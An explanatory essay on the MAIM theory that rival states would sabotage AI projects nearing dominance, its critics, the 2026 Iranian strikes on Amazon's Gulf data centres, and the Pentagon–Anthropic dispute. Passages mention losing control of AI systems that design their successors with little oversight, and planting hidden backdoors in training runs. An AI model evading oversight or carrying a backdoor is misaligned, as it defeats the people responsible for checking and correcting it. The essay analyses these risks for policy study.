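The central claim of *Superintelligence Strategy* is that rival states would sabotage any AI project that came close to giving one country dominance. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. If they are right, good security alone can't keep a leading developer safe, and very good security might provoke a more violent attack.

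### The argument

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons that no rival could counter. Their examples include a way of locating every nuclear submarine, AI that finds every mobile missile launcher, and a missile shield that stops a retaliatory strike. A rival facing such weapons could no longer rely on its nuclear deterrent. Even a defense against one of them wouldn't make the rival safe, because superintelligence would speed up all military invention.

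A promise not to use this power would do little to reassure rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful intent. Rivals would also be in danger if the leader lost control of a superintelligence, since it could harm every country. So a rival has reason to stop the project whether it expects success or failure.

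On this account, the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Automated research could greatly widen a short lead, which is meant to answer people who point out that the United States and China are only months apart. The risk of losing control would also be greatest during a recursion, because AI systems would be designing their successors with little oversight.

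Rivals must also notice the danger and be able to act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja think both are likely. Intelligence services and military hackers routinely spy on foreign AI projects and prepare cyberattacks against their data centres, and they don't need to believe in superintelligence to do so. The projects also make easy targets. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would lose ground to its competitors while it did.

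Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any state bidding for dominance must expect rivals to sabotage its AI project before it is complete, and that this expectation may deter the bid.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the methods of sabotage as a ladder, which a state climbs only as far as it needs to. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), gives more examples, some of which are in the table.

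| Step | What it might involve | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watching a project's chips, data centres and scientists | Secrecy and disinformation; the target may see it as theft |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run; paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables | The developer can return to a saved copy of the model |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling data centres or their power supply | The target may retaliate by other means |
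| Strikes on data centres | Missiles against the buildings and the electricity grid | High risk of war; there may be many sites to hit |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | General war |

A state that starts with the mildest methods gives its rival a chance to back down and shows that it is willing to go further. It may also have to start there because it doesn't know which methods will work. Strikes on data centres have a precedent in the 2026 attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Delaney's list also includes assassinating leading researchers and, at the extreme, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across a continent.

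Theft may belong on the ladder too. A defender of MAIM, commenting on an article by two critics, said that stealing a rival's weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the capability gap that makes the leader dangerous. On that view, a developer that makes its weights impossible to steal removes one of a rival's least violent ways to feel safe.

### A prediction and a recommendation

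Hendrycks and colleagues predict how states will behave and also recommend a policy, and the two are easy to confuse. They write that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, although in their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they say only that they expect it to become the default. They also argue that governments should try to keep the arrangement stable, but they deny that they are calling for attacks.

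They advise states to agree on what each step of the ladder means and to say which projects they would find intolerable. They also advise states to build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and to let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from one that serves customers. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

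This last piece of advice conflicts with the SL5 programme. Delaney lists "Don't pursue cybersecurity level 5" among the policies that follow if one prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues still want developers to protect their weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. A developer that followed all of this advice would aim for security that stops criminals but not the spies and hackers of a major power. Few companies would choose this, and it would also make theft easier.

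A reader can accept the prediction without accepting the advice. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* criticizes the original paper for blurring the two, and a defender of MAIM conceded in reply that the paper could have been clearer.

Delaney later estimated the prediction's probability, with China as the rival and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out sabotage that delays American development by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's judgement. Delaney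 notes that they also interact, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

### A small model of the decision

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how fear, security and retaliation interact when a rival decides whether to sabotage the leading project. Let *q* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will gain dominance, *L* the rival's loss if the leader does, *s* the chance that sabotage works, and *K* the rival's loss from attacking, including from retaliation.

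If the rival does nothing, its expected loss is *q* × *L*. If it attacks, the leader gains dominance only when the sabotage fails, so the expected loss is *q* × (1 − *s*) × *L*, plus the cost *K*. Attacking is the better choice when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *K*

Suppose *L* is 100 and *K* is 10. A *K* of 10 could stand for a one-in-ten chance of a war as bad for the rival as domination.

| Situation | *q* | *s* | *q* × *s* × *L* | Result when *K* = 10 |
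|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly protected project | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | Attack |
| The leader hardens the project | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 | No attack |
| The hardened project gets closer to dominance | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | Attack |

The hardening raises the threshold at which the rival attacks from *q* = 0.2 to *q* = 0.5. The leader can therefore get further before provoking an attack, but each advance uses up some of that margin.

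The leader can also try to change the other numbers. A threat of severe retaliation raises *K*. Disclosure can lower *q* if it reassures the rival, and a believable promise to respect the rival's independence lowers *L*. Putting the project under state control would probably raise *q*, since a government is more likely than a company to want military dominance.

*q* may be low at present. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. This could explain why China has not attacked American data centres. But China would not have attacked them if MAIM were wrong either, so the lack of attacks is little evidence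 for the theory.

The model's most serious omission is that it gives the rival only one way to attack. Suppose the figures in the first row describe a cyberattack, and the rival could also use missiles, which work 80 per cent of the time but cost 20. At *q* = 0.3, the cyberattack has a net value of 15 − 10 = 5 and the missile strike 24 − 20 = 4, so the rival chooses the cyberattack. If the leader hardens its networks until a cyberattack works only 20 per cent of the time, the cyberattack's net value falls to −4 while the missile strike's stays at 4, so the rival uses missiles instead. This is the reasoning behind the advice not to build to SL5.

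The actual risks of a missile strike might be high enough to prevent that switch. Delaney notes that if China struck with long-range missiles, the United States apparently couldn't be sure the strike was non-nuclear. An American president might have to decide how to respond before the warheads landed.

The model also treats sabotage as a complete success or a complete failure, and has the rival decide only once whether to attack. A rival that expects the leader's defences to improve may attack early, while *s* is still high. The model also omits the risk that the leader loses control of its system, which gives a rival a reason to attack even if it thinks dominance unlikely. Above all, the model takes *q* as given, although the rival has to estimate *q* from what its spies can find out.

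### Can a rival see how close the leader is?

Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the United States and China are both likely to misjudge each other. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and start a conflict by sabotaging a harmless project. It might also miss a real breakthrough until it was too late.

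Chips and data centres are the easiest signs of AI progress to count, but they may be poor guides to it, because spy satellites can photograph a new data centre but not a better training method. DeepSeek built R1 for considerably less than comparable American systems cost, partly through better algorithms, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model surprised them.

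Arnold adds that progress may come too quickly for intelligence services to gather and check their evidence. They would also have to watch many developers at once, including at least a dozen in the United States, some with several sites. A project that feared sabotage would hide its progress and perhaps spread false reports that it was behind. Spying also creates tension, because an agent who can judge how advanced a model is may also be able to steal the methods behind it, and a developer that catches the agent can't tell which the agent came to do.

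Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but argue that this is true of any race for superintelligence. They see MAIM as a way to improve visibility, because states that can threaten each other's projects have leverage to demand inspections. Inspectors might check where chips are and use AI to examine what a data centre is doing.

This reply is partly right, since governments would fear surprise even without the theory. But a government that has committed itself to sabotage has more ways to act on a mistake. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an early response published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, also points out a circularity. A state needs inspections to know when a rival has gone too far, but is supposed to win those inspections by threatening to attack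 when the rival goes too far. The state could instead threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail. The essay is part of a series that presents the views of individual researchers, not those of the institute.

The inspection tools are also at an early stage. Hendrycks and Khoja call recent work on them promising, but Arnold warns that they might not be ready until after AI has passed the critical point.

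### Where is the red line?

A missile launch is an unmistakable trigger for nuclear retaliation, but AI development has no equivalent. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which the leader advances in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war. AI systems already help researchers write code, and later ones may do more of the work each year until people contribute almost nothing. It would be hard to say when that became an intelligence recursion.

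Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI's essay objects that this is very late. By then the leader would have systems that could soon produce a decisive weapon, and the rival would have little time to detect them and respond. Drawing the line earlier is also a problem, because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model trained to be better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, and even its developer can't reliably predict how much better.

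Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet rivals have seemed reluctant to test the threshold. Laws also influence behavior despite using vague words such as "reasonable". States could begin with a rough threshold and refine it through talks. If the talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show the leader that it had gone too far.

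The comparison with cyberattacks supports the case for deterrence by sabotage less than it seems to. Everyone would notice if a country's power grid failed, and the only uncertainty would be about the response. With AI research, the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened. An act of sabotage meant as a warning could then look like unprovoked aggression.

Hendrycks and Khoja report that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. Some critics think it could take days or weeks, in which case a red line at full automation would be useless because it would come too late to leave time for sabotage. There is no direct evidence for either estimate, because no one has carried out a fully automated research programme of this kind.

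### Would sabotage stop the project or only delay it?

A developer can recover from many kinds of sabotage. It tracks a model's performance closely during training, so it would probably notice tampering and could return to an earlier saved version. It can repair a damaged data centre or move the work elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney expect that new methods may let developers train a model across many scattered sites, or at hidden or underground ones. A project that needed fewer chips would be even easier to hide.

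Armed attacks have limits too. Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The MIRI essay describes war games in which teams playing the two countries routinely sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects slowed down but continued, and neither hacking nor even missile strikes halted AI development altogether in any of the games observed. The essay acknowledges that the number of games observed was limited, and results depend heavily on the organisers' assumptions about how well sabotage works.

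The best-known precedent is the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz plant. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing operators normal readings. According to MIRI's essay, the worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

People still disagree about how much time Iran lost. In 2012 The New York Times reported that internal Obama administration estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that some experts doubted this because enrichment had recovered. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that the worm had done little to slow enrichment and might even have helped Iran by making it more careful about protecting its plants. Specialists can't agree on the effect of the most closely studied case of cyber sabotage, so a state planning to sabotage an AI project can't be confident about what it would achieve.

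A similar attack that destroyed 11 per cent of a developer's chips would be expensive but would hardly end the project. Sabotage could do more harm by making a developer doubt its own model. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden backdoors in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. The US armed forces might then not trust the model with weapons, and the developer would find it very hard to prove that the claim was false.

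Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A leader that fears sabotage has to divert money and effort from research to protection. It may also choose safer methods if rivals threaten to attack only the riskiest ones, such as an intelligence recursion. And if it hardens everything and refuses to talk, its rivals will at least know what it intends.

Delay may also help a rival more than the critics acknowledge, because the threat to the rival comes from the gap between the two countries. If China trails by seven months and sabotage delays the leading American developer by six, China has almost caught up, even though the American project survives. China loses that advantage if the United States then sabotages Chinese projects just as effectively, which is roughly what happened in the war games.

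### Is there a stable balance?

Under MAD, each side can survive a first strike and still retaliate, so neither gains by attacking first. MAIM has no such safeguard and depends on each side being able to attack first, which Mazarr says inverts the logic that kept the peace during the Cold War. He and two RAND colleagues had already responded to the proposal in the month it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

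States have several reasons to attack early. A state that expects sabotage may attack first to protect its own project. A state that is close to superintelligence may hurry to finish before anyone can stop it, since success might let it block any attack. Its rival knows this and so has less reason to wait.

The threat may also be too weak to deter the leader. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. The leader is certain to lose the project if it stops, but loses it by carrying on only if the sabotage succeeds. As long as it would lose nothing else to sabotage, the leader might as well carry on.

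A rival could change that calculation by threatening something else the leader values, such as its power grid or its armed forces. But this turns the policy from denial (making the project fail) into punishment (making the leader suffer for trying). According to MIRI's essay, strategists often consider punishment more dangerous because it is more likely to escalate.

Fear of retaliation may also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 review of American nuclear policy as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. If it worked,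 the United States could race ahead without the restraint that MAIM is supposed to impose.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that much of this criticism holds MAIM to the standards of MAD, which they used only as a loose analogy. They see a closer parallel in the American effort to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Its aim is to stop a project before it succeeds, so the attacker doesn't need to be able to survive a first strike or to know for certain who carried out an earlier attack. They also reject RAND's description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals are defending themselves.

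Hendrycks and Khoja also defend MAIM more broadly, arguing that the alternative is worse. Without agreed steps and some way to see into each other's projects, frightened governments might go straight to war. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might do so if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's work or stealing its best models. Mutual vulnerability would give both sides a reason to accept inspections, which could eventually replace spying and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

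The parallel with Iran weakens this defence in one respect, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer an attack with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Sabotage that carries modest risk against a much weaker state may be far more dangerous between equals. Mutual vulnerability could plausibly lead to cooperation, but only if both sides survive the period in which each can attack and neither can see clearly what the other is doing.

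Critics have proposed other ways to reach the same goal. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country can dominate. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse and protect its own infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Under these proposals, a developer would benefit from the strong protection that MAIM's supporters regard as a possible provocation.

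MIRI's essay instead keeps deterrence but moves the red line earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which rivals can monitor more easily than research progress. Enforcing that line would prevent advanced AI altogether, including some of its benefits. It would also make a leading developer's data centres grounds for an attack long before their models gave anyone a decisive advantage.

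## Physical attack: the strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones began hitting Gulf data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks on Iran. The strikes are the best evidence so far of what an air attack does to a large data centre and how long the owner takes to recover. They were not preventive sabotage of the kind that MAIM predicts, because the sites were commercial ones hit during a war and there is no public sign that anyone was training a leading model there.

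### What the drones hit

AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three "availability zones" that can take over from one another. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes the company's first notice, which said that "objects" had struck one zone in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 4.30 a.m. Pacific time (4.30 p.m. in the UAE) and started a fire. The fire department then cut the power, including the backup generators. Several accounts put the strike before dawn, probably because someone mistook the Pacific time for local time.

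Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the AWS status log, lists the first errors in Bahrain the next day, 2 March, just before 9 a.m. local time. That night AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and that another had landed close enough to a third facility, in Bahrain, to damage it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some places.

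Two of the three UAE zones were now badly impaired. Customers spread their systems across zones to guard against accidents such as a fire or a power cut, which rarely affect two sites at once. But an attacker can deliberately hit two, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones defeated these customers' standard backup plans.

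Four large UAE banks had trouble with their digital services. The National could not establish whether the damage at AWS was the cause (*Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). Reuters later cited a person familiar with the situation who said the damage had affected some banking operations (*Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Few people outside the Gulf noticed. In *Iran’s revenge*, Chan (2026) contrasts the local disruption with earlier AWS software faults that caused outages worldwide.

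### The later strikes and the failed recovery

AWS at first expected restoring power in Bahrain to take at least a day. On 23 March it suffered a second disruption there. *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Amazon blamed drones in the area. Amazon did not say which site had failed or whether a drone had hit it.

Another attack followed on 1 April. Bahrain's interior ministry said that crews were fighting a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian strike, but didn't name the company. An unnamed source told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Amazon later said that it lost a second Bahrain zone in April, which took the whole region offline. The two accounts are consistent, but Amazon has not publicly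 tied the loss to a particular attack.

In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reports that the Guards cited the American bombing of a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin in Iran as their reason. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* found no confirmation on the AWS status page. The region had already been offline for months, so outsiders could not check the claim by looking for a new outage.

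Amazon's estimates of the recovery time kept growing. At the end of April it said restoration would take several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Any data customers kept only in those places is gone. Work continues on the other two UAE zones, and Amazon has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

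Most customers had left before Bahrain went offline, because AWS had been urging them to do so since March. The rest had no way to rescue their systems. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a status report from a database company that used both regions, says its Bahrain systems could not be moved or backed up. Amazon stopped charging for the damaged regions. Developments Today's *A regional cloud outage turns into a long reconstruction job* cites an estimate by the news site Ars Technica that the waived charges for March alone came to $150 million.

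### Iran's stated reasons

The Iranian news agency Fars said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that the US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and nobody has shown publicly that the strikes affected any military system.

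The limited evidence points the other way. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* cites researchers at Just Security, who wrote that the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data on American soil or on Defense Department bases. Moving that data to Amazon's Gulf sites would have needed special authorisation, and the researchers knew of none. Fars's wording also implies that Iran didn't know what the site was used for. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew.

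RUSI thinks Iran hit the UAE sites deliberately and suggests other motives, such as frightening investors away from the Gulf, hurting American technology companies and making ordinary people feel the effects of the war. NDTV's article, by a doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech, allows for the simpler explanation that Iran hit the data centres because they were easy targets. Data centres are large, fragile and undefended, and Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones, some of which also hit airports and hotels.

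The laws of war protect a civilian data centre, but an attacker may lawfully strike one that serves both civilians and armed forces if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. Because an enemy can't see which customers' work is running in a building, a developer whose models help an army choose targets gives that army's enemies a better argument for attacking the data centres that run its models, including those that do no military work.

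### Threats against named companies

After the first strikes, another Iranian news agency, Tasnim, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. On 31 March, Iranian state media named more American companies that Iran would target, including Apple, Meta, Intel, Cisco, Dell and Palantir. The attack in Bahrain came on 1 April, and on 2 April state media claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

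The Guards also threatened Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, according to Tom's Hardware, which mistakenly places the site in Dubai. OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco and Oracle are involved in the project, a planned one-gigawatt cluster on a campus meant to reach five gigawatts. Of all the threats, this one came closest to targeting a leading developer's own computing power.

Threats like these are a form of coercion. A board that fears for its staff and buildings may delay a project, move it or ask the host government for better protection. The strikes on Amazon made Iran's threats believable, but the threats were poorly suited to extracting a particular concession because they targeted a whole industry over a war that none of the companies could end.

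### Did the strikes achieve anything?

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran tried and failed to make investors doubt the Gulf. The region still has cheap energy, a good position between markets and governments willing to spend $30 billion to $50 billion on a gigawatt of computing. Gulf officials told him they would not slow down, and the investment firm Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. He accepts that American cloud companies are warier than the Gulf's rulers because they answer to shareholders, and that some were waiting to see how the war went.

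Others think the strikes exposed a weakness that will outlast this war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called them "a harbinger of what's to come", and not only in the Middle East. The security researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Fortune that in many conversations with senior officials around the world, he had found almost nobody thinking systematically about such risks. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah.

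Soliman wrote in May, four months before Amazon gave up on Bahrain. In September Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for a major AI data centre project and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings. So far that supports Soliman's view on investment, because a government that redesigns a project still intends to build it. But the critics look right about how vulnerable the data centres are, because a few drone strikes and one near miss started a chain of damage that the world's largest cloud company could not repair in six months.

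The strikes are much weaker evidence about whether a state would attack an AI project in peacetime. Iran was already under bombardment, so hitting Amazon's data centres added little to the retaliation it could expect. By contrast, a state that bombed a rival's training site in peacetime to prevent a breakthrough would be starting a war.

### If the target were a training run

Amazon's customers could move their workloads because AWS had working data centres elsewhere. A large training run is harder to move, since it uses tens of thousands of chips as one machine for months and few other sites are big enough to host it.

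The developer can still resume training from a checkpoint, a snapshot it saves at regular intervals, rather than start again. A checkpoint holds the weights, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust them, and a record of how much of the data the model has trained on. With a common training method, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 14 terabytes, seven times as much as the weights alone at two bytes each. A dedicated 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it to another site in just over three hours.

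After a strike, engineers load the latest surviving checkpoint onto working chips and repeat any training done since it was saved. If they have fewer chips or a different kind, they first have to divide the model among the chips differently.

Suppose a training run should take 90 days, the developer sends a checkpoint to another site every day, and a strike comes on day 60. The table shows how late the model would be. The numbers are invented except for the 18 months, which *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) gives as the low end of the time it takes to build an ordinary data centre.

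| Effect of the strike | Delay |
|---|---|
| Power fails for two weeks but the chips survive | About 15 days |
| Half the chips are lost and the rest carry on at once | About 32 days |
| The site is lost, but an equal cluster is ready in a week | About 8 days |
| The site and all checkpoints are lost, but an equal cluster is ready in a week | About 67 days |
| The site is lost and the developer has to build another | At least 18 months |

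Off-site checkpoints save up to two months of work in this example, but the supply of chips matters far more. An 18-month delay would be more than twice as long as a seven-month lead over Chinese developers. A leading developer would normally have other data centres and could finish the run by taking chips away from customers or other research, which would reduce revenue or slow that research. The first row may also be optimistic. Amazon expected a short repair too, but it had to deal with damaged cooling, local authorities and the safety of its staff before it could switch anything back on.

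### Protecting a site

Distance is the simplest protection. Companies build in the Gulf partly to be near their users. Soliman puts the round-trip delay for data between the Gulf and South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. That difference matters to users waiting for an answer but not for training, so a developer can train far from any likely war and run only finished models near its customers. However, cheap power and Gulf money are reasons to train in the region anyway. Distance also protects much less against a country with long-range missiles.

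Spreading computing across several sites limits what one attack can destroy. Amazon's zones were already separate, but all the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of one another, and Iran could reach every one. Sites need to be far enough apart that the same attacker can't easily hit them all. Such distances make training less efficient, because chips at distant sites exchange data more slowly than chips in one building.

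Much of the equipment a data centre depends on, including chillers, generators and turbines, stands outside. Winter-Levy points out that destroying some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Spare power and cooling equipment, placed well apart and behind earth banks, would make a site harder to take offline.

Putting the servers underground is expensive, but a large project could afford it. Larry Hall, who sells bunkers, told Jones that an underground shell costs about twice as much as an ordinary building, or perhaps $200 million for an average-sized data centre. Ten of them would add only about 4 to 7 per cent to the cost of a gigawatt of computing. Time is the greater obstacle, since Hall expects construction to take more than three years. An underground data centre would also still have to release its heat somewhere an attacker can find.

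Copies of the data in another region are the cheapest protection, according to Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech. But every copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. If each site has a 5 per cent chance of a successful theft in a year, three independent sites have a 14 per cent chance of at least one. Spreading the weights out therefore conflicts with RAND's advice to keep them on a few closely monitored systems. A developer can encrypt the distant copy and keep the key elsewhere, so that a thief needs both. The key then needs its own backup, because losing it would be as bad as losing the model.

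Air defence has to cover whatever remains exposed. On Soliman's figures, about 95 per cent of Iran's 5,208 drones and 93 per cent of its 2,201 ballistic missiles had failed to hit anything by 6 May. He concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible". On the same figures, 403 drones and missiles got through. If a site faces 20 drones and each has a 5 per cent chance of reaching it, at least one will arrive about 64 per cent of the time. Defences built around a single site might do better than a national system that also has to cover cities and airports. But few governments would let a company operate its own missile batteries, so a developer that wants this protection has to ask the state for it.

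## Pressure on terms of use: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials can pressure a developer that depends on the government for protection and contracts by threatening to withhold them. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier from some or all federal systems and contracts on security grounds. Anthropic sued twice, winning once and losing once.

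### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed history. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Three other American AI companies received contracts of the same size, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho.

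The military used a special version of Claude under looser terms than those for the public. The military's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited the two disputed uses. Anthropic couldn't see what the military did with the model, so it relied on the contract to enforce these limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to a new internal platform and insisted on a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.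 For example, an agency can often lawfully buy location records from data brokers, and AI could turn millions of them into profiles of individuals.

Both sides also argued in public. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on what democracies do with AI. When the two met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

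### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets the government allocate scarce materials and pay companies to expand production. The first Trump administration used it to obtain ventilators during the Covid pandemic. Wilfully disobeying a priority order is a crime.

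It is unclear whether the Act could force a developer to change its terms of use. If the limits exist only in the contract, the government would be ordering the same product on different terms, and the rules on priority orders generally let a company refuse a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. If the model was also trained to follow the limits, the company would have to make a new model, which is a bigger demand than asking a factory for more ventilators.

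The government never invoked the Act, so no court has tested this. There is good evidence that Hegseth threatened to invoke it, because an Anthropic executive who attended the meeting described the threat and the government did not dispute her account in court. The threat later hurt the government's case. Lin pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, yet days later the government called the company a danger. A supplier may be more dangerous when the military can't do without it, as officials could argue, but that doesn't explain why they would force a company they suspected of sabotage to keep supplying them.

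### One order and two designations

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, the ban applied to Amazon and Google, which sell services to the military and provide much of Anthropic's computing power.

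Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received notices under two laws that same day.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
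| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld, 2-1, on 25 September |

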